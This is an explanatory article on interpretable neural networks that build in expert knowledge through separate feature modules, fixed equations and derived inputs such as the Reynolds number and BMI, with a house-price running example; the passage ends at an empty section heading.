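# Neural networks constrained by expert knowledge: separate modules for separate mechanisms, compared with black-box models

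## What does it mean to build expert knowledge into a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into a prediction through many small, adjustable calculations. A training procedure automatically adjusts these calculations until the predictions come close to known answers. Building expert knowledge into the network means deciding part of its design before training starts, such as which quantities go in, which of them the network may combine, or which equation its parts must obey. Oceanographers, hydrologists, biologists and researchers who study travel choice have built such networks, usually hoping that each part will represent one real process and be understandable on its own.

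For example, an estate agent might use records of several thousand sales to train a model that predicts house prices. A *feature* is one measured or computed quantity that the model receives as input. Each house has ten features, of which five describe the building (floor area, age, bathrooms, garage, insulation) and five describe the location (plot area, distance to the centre, school quality, traffic noise, distance to a park).

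The smallest unit of a neural network, a node, multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. A *layer* is a set of nodes that all receive the same numbers and pass their results to the next layer. Layers between the inputs and the final output are called "hidden". *Take a Look Around* (2018), a study of house prices with street-view and satellite images, uses a linear price formula as a baseline. This formula is a network with one node, no hidden layers and no nonlinear function.

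The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, such as the average squared gap between predicted and actual prices. *Training* starts from random weights. Each step computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

In a fully connected network, every node receives every output of the layer before. With ten features and two hidden layers of fifty nodes each, that makes 10 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 = 3,050 weights, not counting the constants. Each node in the first hidden layer can mix floor area with school quality and traffic noise, and each node in the second can combine those mixtures. The agent can print all 3,050 weights, but none of them is the value of the building, which is why such a network is called a "black box".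 *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend, which is the sense meant here, and for functions that a company keeps secret.

Someone selling a house may not care whether the model is a black box. *Take a Look Around* includes a fully connected network with two hidden layers on the reasoning that sellers and agents want an accurate price and will happily accept a black box that gives them one. A statistical office has to divide each sale price into two parts, because the international System of National Accounts requires separate estimates for housing structures and for the land under them (Diewert, Huang and Burnett-Isaacs, 2017).

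### Where the knowledge goes in

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) sorts a large body of research by where knowledge enters: the training data, the set of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm, or a check on the finished model. A slightly different division is more useful for designing a network.

An expert can build knowledge into a network by choosing its inputs, leaving out features that should not matter and computing new ones, called derived inputs, from known formulas. The agent might multiply floor area by the published building cost per square metre, so that the network receives a rebuilding cost instead of an area. Von Rueden and colleagues count ordinary feature engineering as part of conventional machine learning because it is so entangled with the other design choices. That entanglement is also a good reason to include it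 here, since a derived input limits what the rest of the network can express.

Knowledge can also enter through the wiring. The agent replaces the single network with two *modules*, sub-networks with their own inputs and their own outputs, and adds the results:

price = B(building features) + L(location features)

No weight connects school quality to B or floor area to L. Each of the ten features belongs to exactly one of the two groups.

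Then there are fixed equations inside the model. Economists who split house prices use what they call the builder's model, which in a simple form is

price = c × S × (1 − d)^A + p × T

where S is floor area, A the age of the building, T the plot area, c the cost of building a square metre, d the share of its value that a structure loses each year, and p the price of land per square metre. A network could supply p from the location features while the equation around it stays as it is. Industrial examples exist too. Von Rueden and colleagues describe a model of electrochemical machining in which known linear relations between the control settings, such as voltage, and intermediate quantities, such as current density, become the connections between the input and the first hidden layer.

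Knowledge can also enter through the loss, as a penalty that grows when predictions break a known rule. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) note in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that this only encourages the property the designer wants, whereas an architecture can guarantee it. The focus here is on knowledge built in through inputs, wiring and fixed equations.

People build expert knowledge into neural networks for several reasons, and making the network interpretable is often not the main one. Von Rueden and colleagues put scarce training data first, followed by the need to avoid predictions that violate natural laws or safety rules. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) remarks that their taxonomy treats interpretability as a side effect. Adding expert knowledge may not make a network interpretable, so someone has to check whether it did.

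### What "this module is interpretable" can mean

The agent points at B and says that it gives the value of the building. That sentence can carry three different claims.

The *structural claim* is that B depends only on its own feature group. Anyone can verify this from the wiring diagram, without data. Changing the school, the noise or the plot does not change B's output for any possible house, including those not in the records.

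The *uniqueness claim* is that the data determine what B computes, so retraining from different random weights gives the same function. The *mechanism claim* is that B's output tracks the real process B is named after, here whatever makes a structure worth money, and keeps tracking that process when it changes.

The structural claim can hold even when uniqueness fails. Suppose that every plot in the town is exactly twice as large as the floor area of the house on it. One training run arrives at €2,000 per square metre of floor and €500 per square metre of plot, so a house of 100 square metres on a plot of 200 comes to €200,000 for the building plus €100,000 for the location. Another run arrives at €1,000 for each, which makes €100,000 plus €200,000. The wiring is correct in both runs, but the second values the building at half as much. Both runs give the same total for this house and for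 every other house in the records, so their loss is identical and the sales data provide no basis for choosing between the two splits. The outcome depends on the random starting weights.

Real towns are less tidy than this, but the same problem arises. Diewert and Huang (2024, revised 2025), in *Decomposing Residential Resale House Prices*, write that regressions of this sort frequently run into trouble because large structures tend to stand on large plots. Diewert, de Haan and Hendriks (2015), in *Hedonic Regressions and the Decomposition of a House Price Index*, worked with sales from a small Dutch city. Even with separate terms for land and structures, they needed outside information on the growth of construction costs to get meaningful separate indexes for the two. These regressions had far fewer adjustable numbers than a neural network. A pair of flexible modules can represent all the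 same formulas and many more, so it has the same problem.

Now repair the example. Let plots and houses vary independently, and let every retraining return the same B and L, apart from a constant amount that can move from one to the other. Uniqueness holds for practical purposes. Suppose, though, that owners near the centre keep their roofs and windows in better condition, and that nobody records the state of repair. Training will credit the extra value to the only feature that goes along with it, distance to the centre, which belongs to L. The module labelled "location" then contains a good deal of roofing, and it does so on every run. (Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.)

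The error becomes visible when something changes, for example when the city pays to renovate the houses on the outskirts. This changes only the buildings, but none of their recorded features, so B returns the same values as before. When the agent retrains the model on the new sales, L changes instead, and its penalty for distance shrinks even though no house has moved.

Uniqueness is therefore not sufficient for the mechanism claim, but it is close to necessary. If two runs value the same building at €100,000 and €200,000, at most one can be right, and the data cannot be used to tell which.

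### Structure first, or explanation afterwards?

*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) divides interpretability methods into model-based ones, where the form of the model makes it readable, and post hoc ones, which people apply to a finished model. Researchers disagree about which approach to take.

Rudin argues for building the structure in. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would equal the black box and nobody would need the original. So every separate explanation is wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the cases. It may also rest on features that the model never used. Rudin's own example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, when it may only have used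 age and criminal history, which correlate with race. The agent could make the same mistake by "explaining" a price model through the name of a district that the model never received. With B and L there is no second model to go wrong, because B's output simply is what the model adds for the building. (Rudin also denies that structure generally costs accuracy, a separate dispute.)

The opposite approach is to train a flexible model first and then examine its internals. The best argument for this is that experts often do not know how to divide a problem into meaningful parts. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) lists this among the practical difficulties of modular design, because the problems people give to neural networks are usually poorly understood. A garage, for instance, is probably worth more in a crowded centre than in a village.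 This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. B + L cannot represent it because the garage belongs to one module and the centre to the other, so the agent ruled it out before looking at any sales. A fully connected network could learn the interaction, and somebody who then studied that network might learn something about houses. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the insides of neural networks, mentions this hope under the name "microscope" AI.

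In the same survey, Räuker and colleagues call current interpretability research largely unproductive. They describe nodes that respond to several unrelated things, so any single interpretation of such a node is likely to be incomplete or wrong. They also warn that a black box with good test results may still have learned an inadequate solution. This warning applies equally to modules. In the town with the proportional plots, for example, every split gets the same test score, so the score can't show whether the modules have learned the right one.

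Rudin has the stronger argument about whether a person can tell what the model computes, at least where somebody knows how to divide the features. But Rudin notes that "explanation" in this debate means understanding how a model works, as opposed to how the world works, and the mechanism claim is about the world. Barbiero and colleagues, who also want interpretability in the architecture, add a condition that partly addresses that claim. A model may use a word from the user's vocabulary only if the word's score moves in the direction the user expects, so enlarging an apple must raise the score for "size". By that standard, the agent would at least have to enlarge some houses and check whether B goes up, rather than just read the label.

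### A short history of modular networks

Weather forecasters were combining known equations with data in the 1950s, according to von Rueden and colleagues, before most neural networks existed. Modular neural networks emerged in the late 1980s, and people interested in the brain developed the early ones.

Primates identify objects and locate them through different pathways in the brain. *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn, 1989) examines the benefits of this division using small networks that had to classify a shape and report its position at the same time. In some networks every hidden node fed every output, while in others the researchers split the hidden nodes by hand into one group for identity and one for position. The split improved performance "only under some circumstances", and it made internal representations more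 efficient provided that both groups had enough nodes.

Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, used the same task but let training determine how to divide it. Their system has several networks called "experts" (unrelated to human experts) and a gating network that assigns each of them a share. The shares are never negative and add up to one, and the output is the sum of the experts' answers weighted by share. During training, each expert is corrected in proportion to the probability that it, rather than another expert, produced the right answer. An expert that is already good at a certain kind of case therefore gets most of the training on it, and the experts come to specialize in different cases. In the simulations, one of nine objects appeared at one of nine places, and the three experts had 36, 18 and no hidden nodes. The expert without hidden nodes always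 learned the "where" task, which is simple enough not to need them, and a larger expert learned the "what" task.

This result is impressive, but the set-up was favourable. The gate received an extra input identifying the current task, and the researchers knew in advance what a sensible division would look like. With vowels, they had a less clear idea of what division to expect. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, reported that the procedure split the vowel problem into subtasks that very simple experts could solve. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found "interesting decompositions" when they compared the system with a single network.

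Another line of work in the 1990s started from written rules. As von Rueden and colleagues describe the method, the designer of a knowledge-based artificial neural network arranges the rules in a hierarchy and turns their parts into nodes. Positive weights stand for conditions that must hold and negative weights for conditions that must not. The designer then adds some spare hidden nodes, perturbs all the weights and trains the network. Some of the rules came from molecular biology, such as the rule that a polymerase binds to DNA only where a specific sequence is present. Each node built from the rules starts with a name, but training can change its weights, so the name records only what the node represented before training. Happel and Murre made the general case for constraint in 1994, arguing that a modular architecture uses prior knowledge to exclude unwanted mappings from inputs to outputs,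 which leaves training a smaller space to search.

Most modular networks today descend from the competing experts. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, points to the mixture-of-experts designs in large language models and names two current motives, cheap reuse of large trained models and the ability to handle many tasks. Neither has much to do with reading the modules. The formal definition in that review is correspondingly broad. A model is modular if it has the form

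f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x))

where m₁ to m_M are the modules and φ combines their outputs. Every module may receive the whole input x. Salatiello allows for modules that work on different parts of x, but the definition does not require it. The agent's model is a special case in which φ is addition and each module receives only its own feature group, so that m₁(x) becomes m₁(x₁), with x₁ standing for the five building features and nothing else. The structural claim comes entirely from that restriction, and a mixture of experts in which every expert receives the full input cannot make it.

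## What does splitting the inputs between modules guarantee?

A network that keeps its feature groups apart and adds up the results computes

F(x) = b + f₁(features in S₁) + f₂(features in S₂) + … + f_M(features in S_M)

where S₁ to S_M are the feature groups, f₁ to f_M are the modules and b is a constant. In the estate agent's model, B is f₁ and L is f₂. This form guarantees that two features never interact unless some module receives both. The same guarantee limits what the model can learn, and a badly drawn group can make an important feature look irrelevant.

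### Cutting the connections

The agent can build two separate networks and add their outputs or, equivalently, start from one fully connected network and hold some of its weights at zero. *Making Neural Networks Interpretable with Attribution* (Afchar and Hennequin, 2020) describes this masking layer by layer. A layer's weights form a table with one row for each receiving node and one column for each number it receives. In the first layer, each node's row has zeros in the columns for features outside its module's group. In the later layers, only blocks along the diagonal keep their weights, so each module's nodes receive numbers only from that module.

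In the house-price network, each hidden layer of 50 nodes has 25 for B and 25 for L. The first layer keeps 2 × 5 × 25 = 250 of its 500 weights, and the second keeps 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 of its 2,500. The output still adds up all 50 results, so it keeps all 50 of its weights. Training therefore adjusts 1,550 of the 3,050 weights, and the rest stay fixed at zero.

Afchar and Hennequin allow one kind of connection between modules. If one module receives only the garage and another receives both the garage and the distance to the centre, the second may also use the hidden values of the first, because those values depend only on the garage, which the second already receives. A connection in the other direction would leak information about the distance into the garage module. They also stop training corrections from passing back through these connections, because the corrections would otherwise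 adjust the module with fewer inputs to suit the one with more.

Even without such links, the modules influence each other during training. The loss measures the error in the total price, so every correction to B depends on what L predicted for the same house. The location features can therefore affect the function B learns, but once B is trained, changing them doesn't change its output.

### Why features in different groups cannot interact

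Take two features, x_j and x_k, that no module receives together. Differentiating F with respect to x_j removes the constant and every module that does not receive x_j. The modules that remain do not receive x_k, so their derivatives stay the same when x_k changes. Differentiating once more, this time with respect to x_k, gives

∂²F / ∂x_j ∂x_k = 0

for every possible input. The effect of x_j on the output never depends on x_k.

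The derivative does not exist at the corners of a network that replaces negative values with zero, or for an input such as a garage, which a house either has or lacks. Using differences between predictions instead avoids both problems. If two houses in the centre differ only in the garage, and two houses in a village differ in the same way, L is equal within each pair and cancels, which leaves the same difference in B. A garage therefore changes the predicted price by the same amount in both places.

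Suppose that a garage adds €30,000 in the centre and €10,000 in the village, and that all four kinds of house are equally common. B + L minimises squared error by adding €20,000 for a garage in both places. Each of the four predicted prices is then wrong by €5,000, and training on more sales or using larger modules will not reduce the error.

The argument also works in reverse for groups that form a partition. If no feature in one group interacts with a feature in another, the agent can recover B, up to a constant, by fixing the location features at some reference place and varying the building. Two additive models that give the same predictions for every possible combination of building and location must have the same modules, apart from constants that can move between them. But sales records contain only some combinations, which is why two very different splits could fit the town with the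 proportional plots. Correlated inputs cause a milder form of this problem.

### What happens when the boundary is in the wrong place

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome be

y = x₁ + x₂x₃

The product x₂x₃ also has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with x₁, so y has variance 2.

With the groups {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, one module can learn x₁ and the other can learn the product, and the model reproduces y exactly. Now use {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, so that the model has the form b + g(x₁, x₂) + h(x₃). Whatever function training finds for g, its correlation with the product is zero, because x₃ is independent of everything in g and averages to zero:

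E[x₂x₃ · g(x₁, x₂)] = E[x₃] · E[x₂ · g(x₁, x₂)] = 0

The same argument with x₂ shows that h(x₃) has no correlation with the product either. The average squared error of the model is therefore

E[(x₁ − b − g − h)²] + E[(x₂x₃)²]

and the second term equals 1 no matter what the modules do. The best choice is g = x₁ and h = 0, which explains half the variance. Somebody who reads this model will see a flat line for x₃ and conclude that x₃ has no effect, although it reverses the effect of x₂ whenever its sign changes.

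A test score does not always expose the mistake so clearly. If x₂ and x₃ each have mean 2 instead of 0, the product becomes

x₂x₃ = 4 + 2(x₂ − 2) + 2(x₃ − 2) + (x₂ − 2)(x₃ − 2)

Its variance is now 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The wrongly grouped model can represent every term except the last, so it misses 1 unit out of a total variance of 10. It explains 90% of the outcome's variance but still gets the relation between x₂ and x₃ wrong.

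### Modules with one feature, two features or many

The strictest version gives every feature its own module. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, trained such networks on medical, financial, criminal-justice and housing data. Each module takes one number and returns one number, so a reader can plot every module as a curve, and with few features the whole model fits on a page. Adding up the values on the curves gives the model's output, so the curves are not the kind of approximation Rudin criticizes. The idea is older than deep learning. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1999 design with one to five hidden nodes per feature, in which a person had to evaluate the curves during fitting.

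To stop constants from moving between modules, Agarwal and colleagues shift every curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and add the removed constants to b. Deleting a module then leaves the average output unchanged. They suggest deleting the curve for race from a model of reoffending. They advise against leaving race out before training, because correlated features would then probably take over its effect.

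An exact description of the model can still describe the world poorly. On records of intensive-care patients, Agarwal and colleagues used two kinds of hidden node, one ordinary and one designed to learn sudden jumps. Both versions predicted deaths about equally well (roughly 0.829 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the second produced visibly more jagged curves. The researchers also trained many copies of a model and overlaid their curves, which directly tests the uniqueness claim. The copies differed most where there were few patients.

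For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum in these models is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The rule against interactions holds only on that scale, so a feature's effect on the probability still depends on the other features. For example, a feature that adds 1 to the log-odds raises one patient's probability from 50% to 73%, but another's from 90% to only 96%.

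Whether two features interact can also depend on the scale of the output. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) discuss the product X₁X₂, an interaction that vanishes under a logarithm because log(X₁X₂) = log X₁ + log X₂. For example, if the value of land is its area times its price per square metre, the two features interact when value is measured in euros but not when it is measured in log-euros. An expert therefore has to choose the scale of the output before deciding which features belong in the same module.

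Single-feature modules do badly with spatial data, where the effect of one coordinate depends on the other. For house prices in California, the curve that Agarwal and colleagues obtained for longitude jumps at the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. The module doesn't receive latitude, so it has to apply the same jumps at every latitude. A fully connected network had a lower error on these data (0.492 against 0.562), probably in part because it doesn't have this restriction. On the intensive-care data, the two models performed almost equally well.

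One remedy is to add modules for selected pairs of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, so GA²M, a widely used family of pairwise models, fits the single features first and then picks the few pairs that best explain the remaining error. Agarwal and colleagues left pairs out to keep their paper focused on single-feature modules.

An expert who knows which features belong together can use larger groups, such as B and L, which oceanographers used in a network that predicts rogue waves. The modules for these groups can represent any interaction among five features, but a function of five features can't be plotted as a curve. The guarantee now covers only interactions between groups, and each module is a small black box.

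### When groups overlap

The agent may try to fix the garage problem by giving the garage to both modules. L can then learn that garages are worth more in the centre. However, the value that a garage has anywhere can now sit in B, in L or partly in each, with no change in any predicted price. For any function h,

B(x) + L(x) = [B(x) + h(garage)] + [L(x) − h(garage)]

Adding a pair module to single-feature modules creates the same freedom. Leave aside the €10,000 that a garage is worth everywhere and consider only the extra €20,000 for a house that has a garage and is in the centre. Here are three ways to write that bonus, in thousands of euros:

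| Version | Constant | Garage | Centre | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 | +20 with both |
| Penalty | 0 | +20 if present | +20 if central | −20 with at least one |
| Purified | +5 | +5 if present, −5 if not | +5 if central, −5 if not | +5 with both or neither, −5 with only one |

All three versions give 20 for a central house with a garage and 0 for every other house. In the first version, a garage alone is worth nothing. In the second, it appears to be worth €20,000, which the pair module then subtracts. Lengerich and colleagues make this point with the logical operations AND and OR, which look like different interactions but are the same interaction plus different single-feature effects.

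One solution is to require that a module for several features contain only what modules for fewer features cannot express. In the functional ANOVA, an older statistical decomposition, this means that averaging a pair module over either of its features, weighting each combination by how common it is, must give zero for every value of the other feature. As long as the features are not completely tied to each other, only one set of modules meets this condition for a given total.

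Lengerich and colleagues compute it by moving averages out of the larger modules, a procedure they call purification. This example starts with the "bonus" version and assumes that all four kinds of house are equally common. For houses with a garage, the pair module gives 0 in the village and 20 in the centre, an average of 10. The first step moves that 10 to the garage module, which leaves −10 and +10 in the pair module. Houses without a garage have 0 in both places, so nothing changes for them. The second step averages over the garage. The centre has +10 and 0, an average of 5, and the village has −10 and 0, an average of −5. Moving these averages to the single-feature module for the centre leaves ±5 in the pair module. The garage module now holds 10 and 0, and moving its average of 5 into the constant gives the last row of the table. When the combinations are not equally common, the second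 step can make the averages from the first step nonzero again, so the procedure repeats. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the remainder shrinks at least as fast as repeated halving.

The ±5 in the pair module is the same €5,000 error that was unavoidable in B + L when only B received the garage. Purification isolates the part of the model that a partition would rule out.

The effect that purification assigns to each module depends on the weights given to each kind of house, so it does not establish which module is "really" responsible. With half of the houses in the centre, the purified garage module gives a difference of €10,000 between houses with and without a garage. If nine in ten houses were in the centre and garages were equally common everywhere, the difference would be €18,000, although every predicted price would stay the same. Lengerich and colleagues therefore insist that analysts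 state the data distribution before interpreting any effect.

The choice mattered in their experiments. With the California housing data, a pairwise model's module for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until they purified it. In models trained on reoffending data, purification changed the single-feature effects considerably, and so did the distribution they used for it. GA²M fits single features first to avoid this leakage, but it still left part of one blood test's effect in its pair modules.

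Their algorithm works on tables of values, which suits models built from decision trees. A neural module would first have to be approximated by such a table. When the inputs are partitioned, neither the algorithm nor the approximation is needed, because only constants can move between the modules.

### Mixing the outputs again

Everything so far relies on the modules meeting only in a sum. Suppose that the agent passes B and L to another trained layer, so that the price is φ(B, L) for some nonlinear function φ. The mixed derivative for a building feature x_j and a location feature x_k becomes

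∂²φ/∂B∂L × ∂B/∂x_j × ∂L/∂x_k

which is generally not zero. B still depends only on the building, so the structural claim survives for B itself. But there is no longer a separate amount that the building contributes to the price. Even the sign of B stops meaning anything, because the last layer can undo any reversal, and B may well go down as houses get larger.

If each module outputs a single number, one weaker guarantee remains. The rate at which an extra bathroom can make up for a smaller floor area depends only on the building, since φ changes the effects of both in the same proportion. If each module outputs ten numbers, that guarantee is lost too.

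A gate can have a similar effect. Afchar and Hennequin multiply each module's answer by a weight that depends only on features the module already receives. The sum of these products would still be additive, because each product depends only on that module's features. But they then divide by the sum of all the weights, as is usual in a mixture of experts, which makes each module's contribution depend on every feature.

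Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*, go further in their system, InterpretCC. Its "group routing" version computes

F(x) = G₁(x) f₁(features in S₁) + … + G_K(x) f_K(features in S_K)

Each feature belongs to one group, and each expert network f_i receives one group. The weights G₁ to G_K come from a gating network that receives all the features. When the finished model makes a prediction, weights below a threshold become zero, so only a few experts contribute. The idea is to tell a teacher, for example, that a prediction about a student was based on regularity and video watching, and that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction".

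That statement is true of the experts but not of the whole model. The gate used every other aspect to select and weight the experts, so a change in a supposedly unused feature can change the prediction. The formula even allows an extreme case in which one expert always answers 1 and another always answers 0, whatever their inputs. The output is then G₁(x), which can be any function of all the features with values between 0 and 1. The gate makes the entire prediction, but the explanation still names an expert.

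Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the gate is a black box. They argue that users want to know which groups the model used and how heavily, and that the reasons for the gate's choice would not help anybody act. That may be right for a teacher deciding what to tell a student, but not for someone who wants to know whether a group of features affects the outcome, because a group with zero weight can still influence it.

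### Who chose the groups, and what the tests found

Swamy and colleagues tested InterpretCC on eight datasets: four online courses, news articles, film reviews, breast tissue measurements and synthetic data. For the courses, the model used 45 features of students' online behaviour to predict whether they would pass. The researchers grouped these features in three ways, by the papers that had introduced them, by dimensions from research on learning such as effort and regularity, and by asking the language model GPT-4. An earlier version of the paper, *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024), includes GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 created a group called "video engagement", but put the frequency of pausing, playing and rewinding videos under "interaction patterns", with more than a dozen other features. A teacher who reads that video engagement did not matter could easily conclude, wrongly,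 that the model had ignored how often students paused or rewound videos.

For text, the groups were the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal library classification. A separate language model assigned each word to the most similar class, so "school" went to social sciences. On the news articles, the most active expert was the one for "language". Swamy and colleagues suspect it received words that had little to do with any class. For the synthetic data, a calculation on the training set grouped the features, and the groups had no human meaning.

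Group routing scored significantly higher than an unconstrained network on two of the eight datasets and about the same on the others. However, for each course the comparison used whichever of the three groupings had scored best, which favors group routing. Averaged over the four courses, the groupings reached 75.6%, 77.6% and 78.1%, against 76.7% for the unconstrained network. One of the two significant improvements was on a course on geographic data, with 81.6% against 73.0%. The test set was a tenth of that course's 452 students, so the difference amounts to about four students. The results do suggest that grouping need not reduce accuracy much here, but because the gate receives all the inputs, they are only weak evidence about a strictly additive model.

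The researchers also showed 56 teachers explanations of predictions for four students and asked them to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. Another version of InterpretCC, which selects individual features instead of groups, scored highest overall at 3.78, followed by group routing (3.41), a self-explaining network that forms its own concepts (3.38) and a neural additive model (3.20). Teachers found group routing's explanations the most concise of the four but the least complete. They saw only text and charts, so they couldn't check whether an expert module had computed what its label implied.

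## What do hand-made inputs add, and what do they hide?

Body-mass index, a familiar derived input, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a module receives one number instead of two. Experts compute such inputs to remove units, build in a symmetry, or give a network a known interaction. The module then needs less data and is easier to plot, but the formula can introduce an interaction between variables that were meant to stay in separate modules.

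### Removing the units

Suppose an engineer wants to predict the force of a flowing fluid on a smooth ball. The force depends on the fluid's density ρ, its viscosity μ (how thick it is), its speed v and the ball's diameter D. A network could take all four as inputs, but the true force can't depend on whether the engineer measures in metres or feet. This requirement lets the engineer replace the four inputs with one.

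Density has the units kg/m³, viscosity kg/(m·s), speed m/s and diameter m. For the units to cancel in the product ρ^a v^b D^c μ^d, the exponents of each unit must add up to zero:

kilograms: a + d = 0

metres: −3a + b + c − d = 0

seconds: −b − d = 0

Choosing a = 1 gives d = −1, b = 1 and c = 1. The result is the Reynolds number,

Re = ρvD / μ

and every other solution is a power of it. Since ρv²D² has the units of a force, the law must have the form

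force = ρv²D² × f(Re)

The network only has to learn f, which the engineer can plot as a single curve. Testing every combination of ten values of each original input would take 10,000 measurements, but testing ten values of Re takes only ten. Water flowing at 1 metre per second past a 2-centimetre ball has a Reynolds number of about 20,000, and so does air flowing at 3 metres per second past a 10-centimetre ball. The test in water therefore also gives f for the larger ball in air.

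The general rule is Buckingham's theorem of 1914. As Villar, Yao and colleagues state it in *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022), the number of independent dimensionless features equals the number of inputs minus the number of independent units, which is 4 − 3 = 1 for the ball. *Data-Adaptive Dimensional Analysis for Accurate Interpolation and Extrapolation in Computer Experiments* (2023) uses triangles to explain why dimensionless features help with unfamiliar data. A triangle with sides of 3 and 5 kilometres is far outside a training set measured in centimetres, but the ratio 3/5 may well be in it.

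Villar's group tested the idea on simulations. They fitted linear models to 1,000 cases of plant cover in a dry landscape, and dimensionless inputs cut the average squared error on new cases from 26.3 to 12.6. They also trained neural networks on 30,000 examples of a double pendulum with springs. On new pendulums from the same range, raw inputs gave a slightly lower relative error (0.0055) than dimensionless inputs (0.0061). When the researchers multiplied every quantity involving kilograms by a random factor between 3 and 7, the error rose to 0.3669 with raw inputs but was only 0.0089 with dimensionless inputs. That test favours dimensionless inputs because the rescaling leaves them unchanged. However, they also gave a much lower error (0.0435 against 0.1885) on pendulums whose masses, springs and lengths came from a wider range.

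*Using Buckingham's π Theorem for Multi-System Learning Transfer* (2023) reports that dimensionless inputs improved precision by 5% to 30% on braking data from real car-like robots. The improvement was larger in simulation, mainly because the real robots did not satisfy all the assumptions.

### Building in a symmetry or an interaction

Distance to the centre, one of the estate agent's location features, is also a derived input. The agent computes it from the map coordinates of the house (x, y) and of the centre (x₀, y₀):

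distance = √((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²)

Using distance from the centre as an input builds in a symmetry, because two houses 3 kilometres away get the same value whatever their direction. It also avoids the problem with separate modules for longitude and latitude in California, because a single curve for distance can show prices falling in every direction.

The same approach works for other known interactions. In the earlier example y = x₁ + x₂x₃, putting x₂ and x₃ in different modules left half of the variance unexplained. If the expert computes the product first, the model b + f(x₁) + g(x₂x₃) reproduces y exactly, and f and g are both straight lines.

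A network without symmetric inputs has to learn the symmetry from examples, often from transformed copies of the training data. For turbulent flow, *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach for Augmenting Turbulence Models* (2018) cites a case that needed copies in 1,000 rotated coordinate systems. *Machine learning for molecular simulation* (2019) points out that a symmetry learned from copies is only approximate. *A Comprehensive Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Predictive Turbulence Modeling* (2017) instead uses 47 inputs that stay the same when the coordinate system rotates. Such inputs can express any single-valued function of the raw quantities that has the symmetry, so they lose nothing relevant if the symmetry is real.

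The evidence on how much data this saves is mixed, and it comes mostly from networks with the symmetry built into their architecture. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) found that such networks needed less data to model interacting rigid bodies, although an ordinary network could catch up if trained long enough on transformed copies of the data. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that, in a test on molecules, networks with built-in symmetry improved faster as the data grew. With little data, though, the network trained on transformed copies sometimes did better, which is surprising because prior knowledge should help most when data is scarce.

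### When two modules share an ingredient

Suppose that a model predicts blood pressure from BMI in one module and height in another:

F = b + f(u) + g(h), where u = w/h²

The groups {BMI} and {height} have no feature in common, and no module receives weight and height as separate inputs. The additive form guarantees that BMI and height do not interact, but weight and height do. Differentiating with respect to weight gives

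∂F/∂w = f′(u) / h²

which already contains height. Differentiating again, this time with respect to height, gives

∂²F/∂w∂h = −(2/h³) × [f′(u) + u f″(u)]

The height module g no longer appears, so the interaction comes entirely from the BMI formula. If f adds 1 unit of blood pressure per BMI point, then 10 extra kilograms add 3.9 units for someone 1.60 metres tall, but 2.5 for someone 2.00 metres tall. The bracket is zero everywhere only if f(u) = a + c log u, in which case f splits into separate weight and height terms, because log(w/h²) = log w − 2 log h.

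This interaction may be what the expert wanted, but it changes the meaning of the height curve g, which now describes a change in height at constant BMI. At a BMI of 25, going from 1.60 to 2.00 metres means going from 64 to 100 kilograms. Someone who reads g as the effect of being taller at the same weight can even get the sign wrong. Suppose g rises by 0.1 units per centimetre. For a person of 1.60 metres and 64 kilograms, one more centimetre at the same weight lowers BMI by about 0.31, so the predicted blood pressure falls by about 0.21 units.

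The same problem arises when the estate agent adds "floor area divided by plot area" to the location features. Extending the house now changes L, the value of the location. L still depends only on its own feature group, so the structural claim is true of the computed features, but not of the measurements used to compute them, which are what the owner and the builder can change.

Shared ingredients can also break uniqueness, just as the garage did when both modules received it. If a third module, k(w), receives weight, the groups {BMI}, {height} and {weight} still have no named input in common. But for any number c, adding c log u to f, adding 2c log h to g and subtracting c log w from k leaves every prediction the same. More data cannot resolve this, because weight and height determine BMI, so the three inputs never vary independently.

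Dimensionless inputs are hard to divide into groups that share no raw measurements. For example, three rates with the same unit yield two independent ratios. Each ratio uses at least two rates, so at least one rate must appear in both. Villar and colleagues constructed twelve dimensionless inputs for the plant-cover experiment, and ten of them include the rate at which water soaks into the soil. Any modules that divided those ten inputs between them would all depend on that rate. To find such overlaps, the designer has to write out each derived input in terms of its raw measurements and check whether any measurement appears in more than one group. The ocean-wave parameters in the rogue-wave network need the same check because they are also derived inputs.

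### What the formula discards

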